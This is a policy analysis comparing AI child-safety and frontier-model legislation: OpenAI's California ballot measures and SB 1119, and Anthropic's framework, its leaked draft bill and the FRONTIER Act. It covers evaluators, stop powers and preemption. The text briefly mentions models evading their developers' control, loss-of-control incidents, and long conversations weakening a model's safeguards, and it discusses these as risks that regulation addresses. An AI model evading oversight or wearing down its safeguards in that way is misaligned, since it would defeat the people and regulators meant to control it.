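OpenAI used some of the tobacco companies' methods. It worked with a respected child welfare organization, and in 2025 the two had already produced AI education materials together. It reportedly funded a coalition without telling everyone involved. Its first ballot measure proposed modest rules that could have displaced stronger ones, much as the Tobacco Institute used its youth programs to oppose taxes and advertising limits.

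The comparison fails on what the merged measure would have required. The measure would have made OpenAI change its product, pay for audits and face state penalties, while "Think. Don't Smoke" left cigarettes unchanged. OpenAI also has more to gain from a safe product than a cigarette maker does, because teenagers have good reasons to use ChatGPT. According to the company's letter to Newsom, nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it each week to learn, look something up, practice a skill or get work done.

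Philip Morris's later campaign for FDA regulation is a closer match. In both cases, a company under heavy legal pressure asked for regulation partly to gain public acceptance, and tried to limit lawsuits or state powers. Each time, health or child safety groups rejected the company's early offer and eventually got a stronger law, which the company supported.

### Did the ballot threat make the law stronger?

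Common Sense Media's first measure threatened OpenAI with bans and more expensive lawsuits, which probably gave the company a reason to negotiate, but the threat of OpenAI's competing measure probably gave Common Sense Media a reason to settle for less.

The merged measure then influenced the legislature. The Assembly committee described SB 1119 as an attempt to build on the measure's framework, and the bill covered the same main subjects. The prospect of a public vote may also have made other companies more willing to accept legislation. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but its April letter called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and contrasted the open legislative process with the ballot proposals.

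But Newsom had promised a new bill before either side filed a measure, and the lawsuits against OpenAI were adding pressure. Legislators might have passed a law like SB 1119 anyway, or even a stricter one if they had started from AB 1064, which would have kept unsafe chatbots away from children altogether. Newsom's veto of AB 1064 makes a stricter law less likely, though he could have accepted a revised version.

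The bill became weaker in some respects after the ballot deadline. The final law lacks the July version's yearly audits, punitive damages and duty to notify linked parents within 12 hours of finding a substantial risk. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*, which cites Politico, amendments on August 28 narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Altman tried to reach Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. It isn't clear whether Altman influenced any of the changes.

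One change closely fits OpenAI's interests. The July version turned off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for all children unless a parent consented. The final law lets companies turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards. In its letter of August 28, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had launched ten days earlier. The company argues that memory helps the chatbot recognize worrying patterns. That may be true, but long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards, and legislators evidently considered this danger when they wrote the exception.

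Others besides OpenAI could also have prompted these changes. Trade groups had objected to the punitive damages and the audits, and Oakland Privacy, which generally wanted a stronger bill, had suggested auditing every two years. The amendments that OpenAI and the trade groups requested in August would help show who obtained which changes. Legislators' drafts from before January 9 would show whether they lowered their aims after the merger.

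New York is a rough comparison because it has no statewide ballot initiatives of this kind. Its legislature passed a chatbot bill in 2026 that built on AB 1064, and some California advocates preferred it because it clearly prohibited simulated friendship with children. This suggests that a legislature could go further without a ballot threat, but New York also has a different governor and tech lobby. If several other states without ballot initiatives pass laws stricter than SB 1119, the case that OpenAI's measure weakened California's law will look stronger.

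## Worked example: Anthropic's proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, an outline for a federal AI law (Anthropic, 2026). It later privately circulated a weaker version as a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Many AI safety advocates attacked the bill, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" on the defensive.

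Congress already had a stronger bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which grew out of a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. LawAI, a research group on AI law, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her to join.

The June draft would have frozen state laws on model development for three years. The July bill would override state rules on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. Bullock had said he would accept roughly this trade with the states. However, the override has no end date. The safety duties don't expire either, and developers must report most incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

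The table compares the three texts. Its last column follows Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, with some details from Bot Mutiny.

| | Advanced AI Framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Models above 10^26 operations. Most duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, licensed evaluation at $5 billion and $10 billion | Developers of frontier models |
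| Harm threshold | California's: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | The same, for blocking a model |
| Evaluators | Independent, with licensing, pooled funding and random assignment as options | The developer hires them, and the largest developers need a federally licensed one | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developer may pay them |
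| Power to write and update rules | An agency reviews coverage every year and may update guidance | Commerce sets minimum standards, and can raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them | No power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| Stop power and burden of proof | A menu of options, some of which go through a court | Commerce can issue an emergency order, must show adequate evidence at a hearing, and gets some deference in court | Commerce must convince a federal court, which gives it no deference |
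| Penalties | Fines that rise with repeat violations and worldwide revenue | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Court orders restricting a model |
| Preemption and liability | Narrow preemption, and only by a strong federal law. Compliance is no defense against lawsuits | Overrides state rules on three subjects and keeps general injury law. Licensed evaluators are mostly immune | Overrides state frontier laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

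### Which developers count

The framework would cover more developers than FRONTIER. Its computing threshold is one-tenth of FRONTIER's, and a developer qualifies through either high revenue or high spending, while FRONTIER requires both. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on training a powerful model but has no products yet. The framework would apply to it in full. Under FRONTIER, the company would have to report serious incidents and, if it released the model, publish a report. It would not need a safety framework or an outside audit, because its revenue is below $50 million.

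FRONTIER also lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but never lower them. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms and chips. Such improvements could let a smaller company train a dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds. This limit protects small developers from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, but it would be safer to let the agency lower a threshold after publishing evidence that cheaper models had become dangerous. Anthropic expected this problem in June and suggested eventually covering models according to what they can do.

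### Who evaluates them

Anthropic's framework warns that companies may go "evaluator shopping", looking for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the work. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the review contained, except for confidential information.

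Several of these ideas resemble the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. But the framework recommends only "exploring" a licensing system, and says only that agencies "could" use random assignment. Amodei was a little firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He wanted the evaluations done either by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

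FRONTIER has two levels of checking. Large developers need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. The largest developers also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The evaluator reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't negotiate changes to an embarrassing report before officials see it. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier result.

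The developer still chooses its evaluator, but Commerce must revoke the license of an evaluator that approves inadequate precautions, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This discourages leniency, but as with regulatory markets, it works only if somebody discovers the mistake.

FRONTIER's evaluations have two other weaknesses. Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that faster drug research justifies a considerable chance of disaster. The bill also doesn't itself require developers to carry out the evaluator's recommendations. A developer has to describe what it will do, and the evaluator gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Commerce could require some corrections by rule, but a legislator who wants to be sure of this should put the requirement in the bill.

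The leaked draft is weaker than both. Hashim reports that it has no standards or licenses for evaluators, which can certify themselves. Developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The auditors in Gujarat were unreliable even though they needed a certificate. Anthropic had described this danger clearly in June, so it knew about the problem when it left out the safeguards.

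### Who can stop a model

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that threatens public safety. The framework is less definite about this. It recommends duties for transparency, evaluation and security, but gives only "possible approaches" to stopping a model, which legislators can combine as they like.

Under one approach, an agency could act when a developer had not completed its evaluations, when the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or when the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to seek these remedies in court.

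FRONTIER gives the power directly to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can cover training and internal use as well as release. It works in steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
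2. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it if new findings support it.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful or lacks a reasonable basis.

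A developer that defied an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. In the earlier example of a company that gained $500 million by skipping tests, the maximum fine would cancel out that gain in 50 days.

The leaked draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before the government could act against a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could stop a model only over an imminent threat above the harm threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, the threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

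Reports could also arrive later under the draft. Both texts give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but the 72 hours start when the evaluator identifies the danger under FRONTIER, and when the assessment ends under the draft. An evaluator that found a danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently wait until 72 hours after the assessment ended to report it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out another imbalance. The judge would have to consider how a stop order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would almost certainly consider that harm anyway. In a doubtful case, though, a judge might read the list as a reason to refuse the order. Adding one sentence to the draft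 would fix this.

The draft also omits the framework's option of stopping a developer that has not completed its evaluations. If the government can block a model only over an imminent catastrophe, a developer that skips the evaluation may keep its model on sale because nobody has the evidence to prove the danger. FRONTIER handles this better, since the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million a day and an injunction to make the developer comply.

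### What states could still do

Hashim found the two bills similar on most questions of preemption. Both would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois but leave states free to protect children. FRONTIER blocks state laws that impose "new" obligations, though, and courts might have to decide whether that includes laws already in force. The draft goes further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

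In exchange for overriding state laws, FRONTIER gives Commerce the power to write and revise minimum standards. It also lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. The leaked draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If its rules went out of date, only Congress could strengthen them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

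Anthropic's views make the lack of such a power hard to defend. Its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, might arrive in 2027. A company that expects such rapid change should want an agency that can respond to it.

The draft also seems to fail a test that Anthropic set in June. The framework opposes preemption unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Those measures include licensed evaluators, random assignment and an agency that can act on an evaluator's findings, and the draft had none of them. An official could have asked Anthropic whether it supported the draft or the framework.

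### Where the draft was stronger

Hashim said the draft meaningfully improved on FRONTIER in how it handled company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of AI that automates AI research. FRONTIER requires large developers to explain how they protect their models from theft, but leaves most of the details to them and to later rules. It doesn't name automated AI research as a catastrophic risk.

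In the framework, Anthropic had called for security across the whole development environment, regular break-in tests and protection against insiders. It had also listed automated research as one of its four main risks, because such research could speed up the other three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

But FRONTIER better reflects one lesson of the Hugging Face hack, because it requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt. In its June framework, Anthropic copied California's narrower definition, which counts a loss of control only if it injures someone, and California's 15-day reporting deadline. Anthropic published the framework before the July hack, when the mistake was easier to make.

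### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic can reasonably defend the much-discussed threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, because it comes from California's SB 53 and FRONTIER uses it too. However, California uses the threshold to decide which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft also uses it to limit when the government can act. A threshold that suits the first purpose may be too high for the second, and this is as much a problem for FRONTIER as for Anthropic's draft.

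Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's framework as a bill, so it drafted one and shared it with a few of them. His statement is quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law, including newer ideas about slowing AI development that it was still working out how to write as legislation. He also called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026) reported the promise four days after the leak, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

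Mowshowitz accepted that a company needn't ask for everything it wants in a bill, but worried that Anthropic's would become a template or anchor. If the developer best known for caution asks for weak stop power, legislators may assume that anything stronger is extreme. Hashim similarly feared that the draft could forestall stronger rules just as Congress was becoming more interested in them.

Anthropic has better reasons than most companies to want a judge involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that when Anthropic published its framework, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. The dispute began after Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September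 2026. The Commerce Department, which would hold the stop power under FRONTIER, had already used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Given this experience, Anthropic could sincerely support safety rules and still distrust the officials who would enforce them.

FRONTIER gives some grounds for that distrust. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, must consult the department's AI security official but can overrule them. Courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified.

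The bill does offer one protection that Anthropic should like, by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. But officials could avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners. Neither bill would have prevented the Pentagon's designation, which rests on the government's power over its own purchases.

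Court review can therefore guard against one kind of abuse, but it can come after the government acts. In June, Anthropic proposed a compromise that would let officials impose a temporary restriction in an emergency but require them to lift it after a set period unless a court agreed. A legislator could add this to FRONTIER by giving developers a hearing before a judge within, say, ten days, with the order in force until then. Mowshowitz, as quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that it couldn't enforce them against everyone. The compromise would address both concerns.

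### Six questions about the leaked draft

Compared with the state laws in force or due to start, the draft would have added a national requirement for outside evaluation, stronger security rules and a federal way to stop a model. But it would have removed the state frontier laws and blocked stronger ones, which Hashim thought were imminent. Calvin argued that getting a court to restrict a model would probably become "harder than under existing law". This is hard to check because a state suing today would have to rely on general laws, such as public nuisance law, and nobody knows whether a judge would use them to suspend a model. Another alternative was FRONTIER, which was pending in Congress and better than the draft on most points.

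Anthropic would mainly have gained protection from sudden government action. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a stop order then would have been very expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic was winning the AI race, citing its two consecutive profitable quarters and its talk of a $30 trillion market. He thought its chief executive's concern might be genuine but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. But the same protections would have helped OpenAI and Google, and light duties do little to hold back small rivals. The draft therefore fits the fear that companies want weak rules better than the theory that they want to burden their competitors.

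The draft would have addressed the source of the harm by requiring developers to secure and contain their models. Its inspections were the weakest part, because evaluators would have certified themselves and been paid by the companies they checked, and earlier regimes give little reason to trust that arrangement. The Commerce Department would have had to win in court to punish a developer, and a court would have had to wait until the danger was imminent and provable.

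The delay of Mythos counts in Anthropic's favor, but the leaked draft showed the same preference for acting late as the company's 2024 requests to weaken California's SB 1047. Anthropic's main reason for loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy, that one company stopping alone can't keep the world safe, is a good argument for a law that can stop every company. An official should ask why the draft made an order to stop so difficult to get.

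An official should have rejected this draft as a bill but used it as evidence. Its provisions on security, containment and automated research would improve FRONTIER. A legislator could add them to that bill, along with random assignment of evaluators, thresholds that can go down as well as up, early judicial review and an end date for the preemption clause. The end date would give developers somewhat less certainty, since state rules could return, but it would make Congress review whether the federal rules were working.

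### What Amodei proposed next

Amodei had already begun asking for more before the leak. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and its November 30 follow-up essay reports that this work has begun.

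In that second essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a more capable model to build the next one, giving people time to test the more capable model first. Neither the June framework nor FRONTIER requires such a wait.

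The essay was also much clearer on state laws than the leaked draft. Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He added that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. This would preserve the negligence lawsuits that the Illinois safe harbor bill would have blocked, though it is less demanding of developers than strict liability.

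Mowshowitz, one of the harshest critics of the leaked draft, strongly agreed on both preemption and liability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted far more. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. Since the United States doesn't have much of a lead over China, they want an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states get ahead. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how hard the technical problem is and whether China would cooperate, and improving the wording of a bill won't resolve that.

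On December 7, Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's lobbying in a long post on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, includes a translation of the post. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic should not have presented the October document as if it were a complete bill, and that the document's preemption clause was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He wrote that it had always sought the strongest rules that were politically possible, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticized it for this.

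Amodei promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that match the November principles, or try to amend bills that don't. According to 凤凰网, he also left room to disagree about how to put the principles into practice and what could pass. The October draft went wrong on such details: who licenses the evaluator, whether an agency can update the rules, and whether a dangerous model stays on the market while the government goes to court. An official can ask Anthropic for its revised text on each of these before relying on the promise.
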